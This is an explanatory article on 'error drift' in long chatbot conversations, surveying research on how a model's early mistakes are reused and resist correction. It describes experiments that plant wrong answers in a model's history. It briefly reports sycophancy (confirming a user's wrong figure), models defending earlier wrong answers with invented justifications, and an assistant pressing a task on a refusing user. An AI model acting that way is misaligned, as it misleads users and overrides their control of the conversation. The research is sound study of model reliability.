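# Error drift in long conversations with language models: how a wrong answer takes hold and why pointing to the mistake often fails to undo it

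## What is error drift, and what does a model read when it answers?

In error drift, a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, makes a mistake early in a long conversation and builds later text on it. After a while it gives the same wrong answer whenever the question returns, even after someone has pointed to the mistake. Programmers know the pattern from debugging. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical session in which the model suggests the same failed fix over several turns, the user pastes in the same error message, and then a new chat produces a solution that works.

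The new chat uses the same model, with the same internal numbers set during training. Only the text the model reads has changed, so an explanation of error drift has to start with what that text contains and how a model uses it.

### One token at a time

Language models work on tokens, short pieces of text that can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. For Anthropic's model Claude, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next in a text, P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁), where wᵢ is the next token and the rest are all the tokens before it. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds that token to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

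Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for". Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If "all" is drawn, the model next reads "So long and thanks for all" and gives "the" a probability of 0.77. A partly random choice has changed the probabilities for what follows. The loop has no step for removing a token. The model can later write "that was wrong", but the wrong token stays in the text, and the model keeps reading it with everything else.

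A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the four words above were the whole list, a temperature of 0.5 would raise "all" from 0.44 to 0.58 and lower "that" to 0.02, while a temperature of 2 would bring them closer together, at 0.35 and 0.15. Near zero, the model picks the most likely token almost every time. At a low temperature, a model that gets the same question twice in the same context will mostly give the same answer, right or wrong, so repetition alone is weak evidence that an earlier mistake has taken hold. To test whether it has, experiments need to compare these answers with those the same model gives when the mistake is absent.

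### Earlier replies come back as input

The context is all the text the model reads when it produces its next words, including its own earlier replies. Its maximum size is called the context window, which can be up to a million tokens, depending on the model, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. A turn is one message, from the user or from the model.

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, although in a chat it can seem to remember. OpenAI describes each request as independent and stateless. To continue a conversation, a developer appends the model's previous output to the input of the next request. Some services now store the conversation and do this automatically, but the model still reads the old text, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens as input. So when a model writes its tenth reply, its input includes its previous nine.

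Those replies are labeled as the assistant's, but the assistant may not have written them. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, developers can write earlier assistant messages themselves, and even the beginning of the reply that the model is about to give. In one of the guide's examples, the user asks for the Latin for "ant" with three options, the developer starts the reply with "The answer is (", and Claude continues with "C". Researchers use this ability to study error drift. They put a wrong answer in the history and compare what the model writes next with what it writes after a history without errors.

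A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem at length in writing before it answers. This writing can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*. The model generates it token by token, like any other text, so a mistake in the third line becomes part of the input for the fourth.

Whether a model also reads its reasoning from earlier turns depends on the model and the settings. The same OpenAI guide shows a conversation that keeps the questions and replies but discards the reasoning. OpenAI's newer instructions add a setting that lets supported models reuse reasoning from earlier turns. At Anthropic, Opus models from version 4.5 and Sonnet models from version 4.6 keep earlier reasoning by default, while older ones drop it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that on the newest Claude models, reasoning stays usable only while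 everything before it is unchanged. If a developer edits an earlier message, the service either rejects the request or leaves out the affected reasoning.

If the service discards the model's earlier reasoning, the model may later read a wrong result with no steps to check. The model also reads the faulty step if the service keeps the reasoning, and it could then catch the mistake or copy it. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, Anthropic's servers can replace its early part with a summary, which can keep a wrong figure but omit the calculation behind it.

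### The four stages

A small shop sum shows the whole process. A coat costs 80. The shop takes 25% off and then charges 10% tax on the reduced price. The right total is 80 × 0.75 × 1.10 = 66. Suppose a model nets the two percentages, 25 − 10 = 15, and writes 80 × 0.85 = 68. (A current model would very likely get this right. The sum is small so that a reader can check every number, and it stands in for problems where nobody can do that at a glance.)

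That first mistake is the first stage. The error locus is the step, line or assumption where the first mistake was made, which here is netting the percentages. With a discount d and a tax rate t, the right factor is (1 − d)(1 + t) = 1 − d + t − dt. Netting leaves out the dt term, which here is worth 0.25 × 0.10 × 80 = 2, the tax on the 20 that the customer never pays.

The second stage is reuse. The user asks for three more figures, and the model calculates each one from the 68 in its context.

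| Quantity | Worked out from 68 | Right value |
|---|---|---|
| Price of three coats | 204 | 198 |
| Change from 100 | 32 | 34 |
| Tax included in the total | 68 − 60 = 8 | 6 |

The new arithmetic is all correct. The last line contains a clue to the error, since 8 is 10% of 80, not of 60. But 60 + 8 is also 68, so the same line can seem to confirm the total. The context now contains four replies that agree with each other, and all four depend on the same wrong step.

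Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, formally model how this happens when the assistant misreads the user. An assistant asks what departure time would suit, and the user answers "Not before 6 p.m." The assistant records the opposite, a flight before 6 p.m. In their model, the assistant keeps a list of such constraints and considers only the flights that satisfy all of them. Each new entry can only remove flights. Once the misreading has removed the right flight, no later entry can bring it back, however accurate it is, and every flight the assistant then offers is wrong.

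An ordinary chat is less strict than this, because the user's own words are still in the context and a model could reread them and drop the bad entry. So the formal picture explains why an error lasts if nothing revises it, but experiments are needed to find out how often models do revise.

Settling, the third stage, is the point after which the model gives the same wrong answer whenever it continues or is asked again in that context. In the coat example, the model now answers 68 each time it is asked for the total. Settling depends on both the model and the context, so the same model may well give 66 as its clean-slate answer, which is its answer to the same problem in a fresh context without the earlier attempts.

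The fourth stage is resistance to correction. The user writes that the model should not have combined the percentages, because the tax applies to the reduced price. This is a directed correction, which says where the error is, with or without a reason, but does not give the right answer. The model may agree fully in its reply and still end on 68. A plain "that's wrong" gives the model less information. Morosini and colleagues point out that in the flight example, the user's rejection of a flight shows that the offer was wrong but not which earlier entry made it wrong.

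The opposite outcome is restoration, a return to the accuracy the model has on the same problem with no earlier mistake in its context. Because accuracy is a rate, a single answer of 66 after a correction does not show whether it has been restored. If the model gets the coat right in 90% of fresh contexts, full restoration means 90%, and a correction that brings it to 60% is a partial restoration. Many mistakes end at the first of the four stages.

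### Names for parts of the process

"Error drift" is not a standard term, and researchers study parts of the process under several other names. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use "self-conditioning" to mean that a model makes errors at a higher rate because its own earlier errors are in the context. Nam and colleagues use "pigeonholing" for cases where a bad context narrows a model to a few answers and leads it to repeat the mistakes it has read. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, use "contextual drag" to mean that a wrong attempt in the context makes new attempts more likely to have a similar structure. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) uses "get lost in conversation" for models that answer before they have the information they need and then rely on those early answers. "Feedback friction" is a model's failure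 to make full use of good feedback on a wrong answer.

These terms do not match the four stages exactly. Self-conditioning and contextual drag mostly concern reuse, and feedback friction concerns resistance. Pigeonholing is broader than error drift, because Nam and colleagues also count cases where the text in the context is correct but narrows what the model writes next.

### Failures that look similar

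Drift requires that an earlier error affect later ones, so a single mistake is not yet drift. If the model writes 68, then works out the price of three coats from the original 80 and gets 198, it has made one error and not used it in the next calculation. Many separate mistakes need not be drift either. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, whatever came before, will finish a hundred steps without an error only about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power 100), so long tasks can fail often just because independent errors accumulate.

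Forgetting is different from error drift. Suppose the user says at the start that coat and delivery together must not cost more than 70. A dozen messages later the model, which has the coat right at 66, recommends express delivery for 9 and gives a total of 75. All the sums are correct and the replies agree with each other, but the model no longer applies the limit. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* reports a marked form of this, in which models adjust too much to the latest turn and neglect the ones in the middle. A chat service may also drop the oldest messages once the context window is full. Either way, restating the limit supplies what was missing. In the original coat example, by contrast, the price, the discount and the tax rule are all still in the context, along with the wrong answer of 68.

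Goals and tone can also shift slowly without any false statement. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, call this "context drift". For example, a summarizer may gradually lose the tone the user asked for. They measured the gap between a model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, a reference model that read the same conversation along with the original goal. The gap levelled off, and reminders of the goal lowered it. For the smaller of their two Llama models, the estimated level where the gap settled fell from 20.4 to 17.6.

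The measure tracks distance from another model, and Dongre and colleagues warn against taking it for correctness, so the result isn't good news about error drift. A reference model that finds 68 in the history might well repeat it, and the gap would then be close to zero while the answer stayed wrong.

Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, describes a related shift, in which past interaction comes to shape the output more than the current message does. In Yao's main scene a tired user keeps refusing to write a report, and the assistant keeps returning to the report, because earlier messages had established how much the job mattered. The paper is a conceptual framework with no measurements. Its mechanism does resemble reuse, since the system's earlier inferences stay in the context and feed the next ones. What the user loses in that scene, though, is control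 over the conversation, and no sum has gone wrong. (Dongre and colleagues use "alignment drift" in another sense, for departures from intended policies or values.)

In sycophancy, the error starts with the user. Nam and colleagues define sycophancy as a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of factuality. The user writes, "I make it 68, is that right?", and a model that would have reached 66 by itself confirms 68. This can easily turn into error drift, because the confirmation is now one of the model's own replies, and later replies can build on it. But a sycophantic model should be easy to talk out of either answer, the wrong 68 or the correct 66, whereas in error drift the model keeps its wrong answer even when the user is right.

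The most similar term, "answer drift", describes a nearly opposite failure. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) define it within a single working-out. They extract, in order, each answer the model commits to, for instance wherever it writes "the answer is X". The working-out shows answer drift if the last answer is wrong and at least one earlier answer was right. For example, a model shows answer drift if it reaches the right answer, 66, then writes "wait", nets the percentages and finishes on 68. In error drift, an observer sees a sequence like 68, 68, 68, which does not fit this definition because the right answer never appears.

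Lee and colleagues wanted the definition for use in training models. A standard training method scores every token of a model's reasoning by the final answer alone, so it penalizes the good reasoning that reached 66 along with the later reasoning that abandoned it. Their method scores each stretch of reasoning between answers separately. A model prone to answer drift would often do better to stop at its first answer, but if a model has settled on 68, stopping there would only leave the mistake uncorrected.

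## Why does one mistake make the next more likely?

Independent errors alone can make a long task fail. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets t steps in a row right with probability pᵗ. Sinha and colleagues use this to work out how long a task can be before the chance of an error-free run falls to a chosen level s. Setting pᴴ = s and taking logarithms gives the length H:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

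For an even chance of an error-free run, s = 0.5 and ln(s) is about −0.693. With p = 0.99, ln(p) is about −0.01005, so H is about 69 steps. With p = 0.999, H is about 693 steps, so an improvement of less than one percentage point on each step lets the model go ten times as far. If the chance of an error-free run has to be 90%, H falls to about 10 steps for a model with p = 0.99.

The formula assumes that p stays the same throughout, regardless of earlier errors, and that the model never corrects itself. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made much the same assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". ("Autoregressive" means generating text one token at a time.) Sinha and colleagues also made these assumptions, but they use the formula only as an illustration. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats it only as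 a baseline.

The share of runs that finish without any error can't show whether one mistake makes the next more likely. If a model gets 1% of steps wrong when it has made no errors, but 40% wrong straight after an error, its chance of 69 error-free steps is still about one half, because the 40% rate applies only after an error. Errors then come in clusters, with each new one followed directly by about 0.67 more on average (0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + …). An experiment therefore has to look at what the model does after a mistake.

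### A running sum with planted errors

Sinha and colleagues built a task for this purpose. The model reads a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each round the user names one or more words, and the model replies with the running total of all the values so far. In an example from their prompt, the first words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), so the model should reply with 57. The next words, "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), bring the total to −39. The model needs no outside knowledge or planning, so any error comes from carrying out the steps.

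In the main experiments, the user named one word per round and the model had to answer immediately, without writing out any working. The models came from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, and had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training sets. All but the smallest got the first round right almost every time, but the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching round 15 without a mistake. Self-conditioning can't explain that figure, because a run counted as a failure from its first error. Part of the difficulty seems to come from having to look up a word and add two numbers in the same round. When Sinha and colleagues tested these tasks separately, the models were almost perfect at both, even over many rounds.

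To measure self-conditioning, they used a different score, the accuracy of each round by itself. A round counts as correct if the model changes its previous total by the right amount, even if that previous total was wrong. For example, if the total should be 57 but the model has written 50, and the next word is worth 10, a reply of 60 counts as correct. The score therefore counts only new errors, not those carried over from earlier rounds.

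Accuracy on this score also fell as the conversation went on. This could be because the context was getting longer, which is known to hurt models' performance whatever the text contains, because it was filling up with the model's own mistakes, or both. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues wrote the earlier replies themselves, in the model's usual format, and chose what share of them would be wrong. If every earlier reply is right and accuracy is still lower at round 100 than at round 1, the length of the context must be responsible. If accuracy at round 100 falls further as the share of wrong replies goes up, the errors are responsible for the additional drop, because the length has not changed.

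Accuracy at round 100 was below its starting level even when the history contained no errors, and it fell further as the rate of planted errors rose.

Increasing model size helped with the length problem but not with the effect of earlier errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at round 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse as the number of planted errors increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to produce a likely continuation of their context, which is how they can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. A transcript full of wrong totals is also a set of examples, and its likely continuation is another wrong total. Larger models are better at continuing patterns, so more size need not help. The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't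 test it directly.

The running sum is an artificial task, and real work may offer more chances to notice an error. Sinha and colleagues also looked through annotated failures from three benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software over many steps. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions that need research and tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). These figures are rough because they come from a search for annotations that described an agent repeating earlier mistakes, and an agent may repeat a mistake simply because it can't do the task.

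### What changes when the model reasons first

The same experiment had a very different result with Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which write out their reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at round 100 stayed stable whatever the planted error rate, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards reasoning models for reaching a right answer, which may weaken their tendency to simply continue the text. The second is that the software removed the reasoning from earlier rounds, so the model worked on each new round more independently. The written reasoning gives some support to the second explanation, since the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. They did not need those answers in this task, because all the words and their values were still in the context and a model could in principle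 rebuild the total from them.

Sinha and colleagues also prompted ordinary Gemma3 models to work step by step, and these models still self-conditioned. But the models stopped writing out their working if the earlier rounds contained none, so the history had to include it, along with any errors. They therefore differed from the Qwen3 thinking models in both their training and the history they were given, and either difference could explain the result.

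The explanation matters because some newer models, including Anthropic's, keep their earlier reasoning in the context. Qwen3's stability should probably carry over to these models if it came from training, but it may not if it came from the removal of earlier reasoning.

There is evidence that reasoning does not protect a model on every task. Cheng and colleagues found that a wrong draft in the context still made some reasoning models perform worse, including GPT-OSS-20B. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could use up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, also lost accuracy in the pigeonholing experiments.

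### Asking the same question again

In those experiments, Nam and colleagues tested two ways for a wrong answer to get into a chat. In the first, the user says "I think the correct answer is" followed by the wrong answer. In the second, the assistant appears to have already given the wrong answer, and the user asks the question again. In tests of the largest models, this was repeated up to five times. Nam and colleagues usually planted the model's own most common wrong answer to that problem. If the model never got a mathematics problem wrong, they planted a random number from 0 to 100.

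The table shows the average drop in accuracy for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, relative to their accuracy on the same problems without a planted answer.

| Task | User suggests the wrong answer | Assistant has already given it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (spatial reasoning) | 39% | 37% |
| Coding | 45% | 36% |

Nam and colleagues sum this up as a drop of 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding.

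In a test of three small open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, performance fell almost steadily as the number of planted mistakes rose from one to five. The models answered multiple-choice questions on six benchmarks after one, two, three or five mistakes. Averaged over the benchmarks, one mistake lowered performance by 10% to 42%, depending on the model, and five lowered it by 24% to 62%.

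Most of the new wrong answers matched the planted one. Nam and colleagues gave seven open models graduate-level science questions with four options each, and counted how many of their wrong choices were the planted option. A model that picked at random among the three wrong options would match it about a third of the time. After ten repetitions, the share that matched ranged from 75% to 99%. The planted options in this test were chosen at random, so the models were not just returning to a mistake they were prone to. How reliably a model solved a problem at first also had little correlation with how well it did after reading wrong answers.

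The mathematics test had only 43 problems, all about shapes. For the coding test, Nam and colleagues chose 50 problems for each model from those it had failed on its first try. The 40% therefore applies to problems that were already hard for the model, not to coding in general. In the chats, the user only asks the same thing again, without saying that the answer is wrong or pasting in an error message. A user who knows that something is wrong would normally say so, and these results can't show how much that would help.

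They also measure something different from the running sum. Each round of the running sum asks for a new number, so a model can't repeat the same mistake by copying its last answer unless the new word is worth zero. Here the question stays the same, so the model can copy its old answer. Together, the two studies suggest that wrong text in the context leads a model to repeat old mistakes and also to make new ones. Consistent with this, Sinha and colleagues got better results by shortening the history, and Nam and colleagues by training models on synthetic errors.

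### Exposure bias and snowballing

The idea that a model's own output can lead it to make more mistakes is older than chatbots. In basic training, a language model predicts each next token of text that people wrote, so the preceding text is usually sound. In use, the model continues its own output, including any mistakes, which it has had little practice doing. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Sinha and colleagues recount that in 2015 Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues proposed training language models with reinforcement learning as a remedy. A model would then encounter its own mistakes during training and could learn to correct them instead of adding more.

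Exposure bias and self-conditioning are related ideas that both predict more errors after an error, but for different reasons. Exposure bias means the model handles text with errors badly because such text is unfamiliar. In self-conditioning, the model picks up on the errors and continues in the same manner. The large share of copied answers in the pigeonholing tests fits self-conditioning better, since unfamiliar text alone would not explain why a model repeats the same wrong option.

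A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a chatbot gives a wrong answer and then has to justify it. For example, after saying that 97 is not a prime number, it may invent two factors. The researchers built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and supported it with at least one false claim. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognized 87%.

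So in most cases the models had the relevant knowledge but defended an earlier answer with claims they would reject elsewhere. Both models are now several generations old, and current models usually reason before they commit to an answer, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, revisited snowballing with newer open models of up to 32 billion parameters. The study checked long factual answers claim by claim and compared what followed false claims with what followed true ones. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. The ratio rose with model size and reached 1.71 at 8 billion parameters. Because some topics are harder than others, such a ratio could appear without snowballing, so Chakrabarti repeated the comparison using only answers that contained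 both true and false claims. The effect remained. This check addresses differences between topics, but one part of an answer can still be harder than another.

The title is stronger than these figures support. After a true claim, the chance that the next one was false fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the largest of this group. Multiplying by the ratios gives about 80% for the smallest and 50% for the largest after a false claim, so the larger model was still more accurate in both cases. The pattern is similar over whole answers. On one benchmark, Qwen3-32B began with about 11% of its claims false and ended with about 28%, while the smallest model went from 63% to about 72%. Larger models' error rates grow faster over an answer, but start much lower.

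Chakrabarti also tried to interrupt the process by using a stronger model to adjust the weaker model's next-token probabilities between one false claim and the next claim. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. The adjustment kept the average disagreement between the two models fixed, to rule out the possibility that the stronger model simply supplied better facts. But it still needed a second model that knew more, so it can't show what a model could do by itself.

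### One wrong number carried forward

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) shows how different parts of a long task can fail in different ways. Serval gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a ledger of 400 records to process one at a time. Each record had a short code, two whole numbers and a random string. The model had to reply with a count of the records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the string. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead. The model's own replies went back into its context, whether or not they were correct.

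Scored separately, the parts behaved quite differently over 20 runs:

- The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps.
- Errors in copying the code and adding the numbers stayed at around 0.4% of steps, though a moderate rise is possible.
- The chance of a first mistake about duplicates went from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

In some of the late mistakes about duplicates, the model failed to recognize a code from 150 or more records earlier. In the rest, it reported a new code as a repeat. It did this once in the first half and 39 times in the second.

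A rise like this can happen without self-conditioning, for example because the model has a longer list of codes to remember. When Serval recounted using only steps with no earlier error of any kind in the history, the error rate still rose, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. Those are very few errors, and Serval chose this check after seeing the data. Still, the result is a good reason to be careful with any study that infers self-conditioning only from errors becoming more common late in a task.

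Serval then planted a mistake in the part that had been perfect. After the first hundred records, the software added 10 to the count in one of the model's own replies and let the run continue. In all 20 runs the model carried on from the wrong number, and 16 to 20 steps later the count was still exactly 10 too high. The model never went back to recount the records. Under Sinha and colleagues' scoring, these later counts would all be correct despite being 10 too high, because each adds one to the count before it.

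This is pure reuse, the second stage of error drift, and it happened in the part of the task the model did best. It also happened with mistakes nobody had planted. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count at some point in all 20 runs and rarely recovered. On one of the two computers, 5,072 of the 8,000 replies had a wrong count. The irrelevant text had no clear effect on copying and adding.

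After a planted error, stating the right count before every message made the count correct again within two steps in all 20 runs. A single reminder was less reliable. In a test with the irrelevant text, Serval gave one reminder after the first counting error in 15 runs. The count then stayed right for at least five steps in 8 of them, but later went wrong again in 4 of those 8.

The study covers one small model on one artificial task. The model was told to keep a count, which makes it natural to add one to the last number. The results might be different with thinking turned on.

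### Errors in real agent runs

Planting errors lets researchers test whether one mistake causes the next, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in real work. The largest count so far comes from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which studied 2,518 runs by agents based on Claude, GPT, Gemini and other models. In the software and computer-use tasks, every step was labeled correct or incorrect. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, where agents work in a terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

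These 11- to 14-fold jumps are far larger than anything in the controlled experiments, and they almost certainly overstate the effect of one error on the next. An agent that adopts a bad plan may need ten steps to carry it out, so a single bad decision can be labeled as ten errors. Any agent will also make several errors in a row on a hard stretch of a task, whether or not it remembers the earlier ones. Rahman and colleagues tried to separate fresh mistakes from consequences of earlier ones, using a language model to judge. Fresh mistakes made up 58% of all mistakes in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third.

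Comparing repeated runs by the same model on the same task removes some of this doubt. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) makes this comparison using a benchmark with three runs for each pairing of model and task. The paper measures how far an agent strays from the usual path, meaning the tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs. Wang and colleagues report that after one tool call off that path, the next is 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off it too. Neither the model nor the overall task can account for that difference. However, an unusual tool call isn't always a mistake, and an agent that takes a different but valid route will also make several in a row.

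One large benchmark seems to point the other way. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked requests to online services. The models passed 93% of the single subtasks and 74% of the 20-part chains, excluding chains that no model passed. If errors were independent, multiplying the subtasks' pass rates should predict a chain's pass rate. The actual rate was 33 percentage points higher than that prediction.

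That result counts against the simple formula, but it isn't evidence against self-conditioning, which begins only after a first error. Much of the gap may arise because only some of the later parts depend on earlier ones, and the grader checks an earlier part only if something later needs it. An agent can therefore skip some of the work, and the typical successful run on a 20-part chain took only 14 calls. An agent can also pass after making mistakes, since it can make a bad request, read the error message and try again.

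Recovery of this kind breaks the formula's other assumption, that a model never corrects itself. Rahman and colleagues found that after a first mistake, agents still solved the task 72% of the time in software engineering but only 19% in computer use, a difference they attribute to feedback. A coding agent can see from a failing test that something is wrong, even if its own reasoning has missed the error, and a passing test confirms the repair. The running sum provided no such feedback. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) point out that the evidence for self-conditioning comes from planted histories with no outside environment, so it can't separate the effect of reading about an error from the effect of its consequences.

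Wang and colleagues use a small calculation to show how much recovery can matter. In their model, a run without errors has a 3% chance of developing one at each step. A run that contains an error has a 5% chance per step of failing permanently, and some chance r of recovering. Only about 10% of runs survive 100 steps when r = 0, compared with about 60% when r = 0.25, although the agent makes its first mistake just as early in both cases. The numbers are illustrative, and real values of r will depend on whether the agent or someone else notices the error.

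## When does a model settle on an answer, and how sure is it?

Experiments that plant a mistake show how a model handles a wrong answer, but not how wrong answers arise in ordinary chats. They commonly arise when the user explains a task bit by bit and the model answers before it has enough information. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* studied what happens next in more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

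### A task in pieces

The researchers took complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each one into pieces that together contain the same information. The first piece always gives the aim. In one example, the user starts by asking how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours.

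Suppose a model answers "3 hours" before it reads that the snowballs melt. It could then recalculate from the rates and get the correct answer, 5 hours. Or it could patch its old answer: 24 snowballs melt in 3 hours, and making 24 more takes 1.2 hours, so the total is 4.2 hours. That total is wrong because snowballs keep melting during the extra 1.2 hours. The error locus is the assumption behind the first answer, that no snowballs melt.

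In the experiment, GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had the whole instruction and revealed at most one piece per message, choosing the piece that best fit the conversation. The tested model was not told that more information was coming. Software scored every full answer it gave, and the conversation ended when an answer was right or the pieces ran out. According to the version of *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* published in 2026, each conversation received the score of its best answer. A model therefore had several tries when the task came in pieces and only one when it came whole, which should make any drop in score from splitting the task look smaller.

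The 15 models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the strongest at the time. Each worked through about 100 instructions per task, ten times in each setting. The table shows GPT-4.1's average scores out of 100.

| Task | Whole instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97 | 89 | 73 |
| Database queries | 93 | 87 | 46 |
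| Commands to other software | 95 | 99 | 63 |
| Math word problems | 92 | 90 | 71 |
| Table captions | 55 | 54 | 29 |
| Summaries with citations | 27 | 27 | 13 |

Performance fell by an average of 39% across all models and tasks when the pieces came one at a time. When the same pieces came in a single message, models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

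In a smaller test on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction across two messages did about as much harm as splitting it across eight. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost as much performance as the other models, whereas the Qwen3 thinking models stayed stable in the running-sum task whatever the history contained.

Translation was an exception. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a German document about as well when the user supplied it two sentences at a time as when they got it all at once. The new sentences didn't invalidate the earlier translation the way the detail about melting snowballs invalidated the earlier answer. Spreading a task over several messages seems to hurt performance mainly when new information should change what the model has already written.

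### Aptitude and unreliability

The researchers split the drop into two parts. Take the ten scores S that a model gets on one instruction in one setting, each from 0 to 100:

- Aptitude is the 90th percentile of S, roughly the score in a very good run.
- Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the gap between a very good run and a very bad one.

Averaged over all instructions, aptitude fell by 16% when the task came in pieces, while unreliability rose by 112%, to a gap of about 50 points.

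The paper illustrates the difference with ten instructions, each run ten times, and a model that averages 60. If the model always solves six instructions and never solves the other four, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If it instead solves each of nine instructions in six or seven of its ten runs and never solves the last, its aptitude and unreliability are both 90.

These measures are coarse on tasks that a model can only pass or fail. With ten runs and the usual way of computing percentiles, an instruction that the model solves anywhere from two to eight times scores 100 for aptitude and 100 for unreliability. A fall from eight successful runs to two would therefore leave aptitude unchanged. The small drop in aptitude shows that models could still solve most of the tasks in some runs, but it doesn't show that they solved them nearly as often.

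Large differences between runs of the same task suggest that chance variation early in a conversation determines whether it goes well. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness, cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 when it received the full instructions at once. When the task came in pieces, unreliability was still 29.7, even with both GPT-4o and the simulated user at zero. Models can vary slightly even at that setting, and one different token in an early reply can change every later message.

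### What an early answer does

In the Python and word-problem tasks, the average score was 30.9 when a model gave its first full answer in the first fifth of the conversation. The average rose steadily the later that answer came, reaching 64.4 when it came in the last fifth.

The experiment didn't control when a model first answered, so this comparison can't prove that answering early causes the failure. A model's replies may, for example, include more questions in conversations that it would have handled well anyway. The trend also has exceptions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 66.4 when it first answered in the fourth fifth of the conversation, but only 50.2 when it first answered in the last fifth.

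The length of the answers is further evidence. In four of the tasks, the last answers in a conversation were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the whole instruction given at once. Even among fully correct Python programs, those from split tasks were 27% longer. The researchers think models keep material from earlier attempts after the assumptions behind it prove wrong. That would be the kind of reuse involved in error drift, although length is only an indirect sign of it.

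### Is the user's meaning the real problem?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, explain the same drop differently. They consider an early answer reasonable for a model that has learned to be helpful, since users dislike endless questions. They think the trouble arises because people express themselves in fragments that different users mean differently, and the model interprets them as an average user would mean them. The simulated users also never object to a wrong answer but just add the next detail, which a model can take as approval.

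Liu and colleagues write the chance of a reply R, given the conversation C, as a sum over the things the user might want, I:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

The paper argues that a model's ability to handle a request it has understood stays about the same over a conversation, while its ability to infer the request from the conversation gets worse.

They repeated the experiment with newer models on four of the tasks, revealing the pieces in a logical order. GPT-5.2 fell from 92.7 to 48.5, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking fell from 94.7 to 60.8. They then added a second model, a mediator, that read the conversation and rewrote it as one complete request for the first model to answer. The mediator followed a few general rules that another model had written by comparing failed conversations with successful requests. With the mediator, GPT-5.2's score rose to 72.6 and DeepSeek's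 to 81.9.

Liu and colleagues also claim that larger models and better training can't solve the problem alone, because the conversation lacks the necessary information. That is true when the model gives its early answer, but by the end the user has supplied every piece, and models did well when they read those same pieces in one message. The mediator had only the conversation and its general rules to work from.

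The mediator's success also leaves the cause unclear. One of its example rules is to ignore the AI's responses and collect details only from what the user wrote, so the rewritten request is both clearer and free of the old wrong answers. Either change could explain the improvement.

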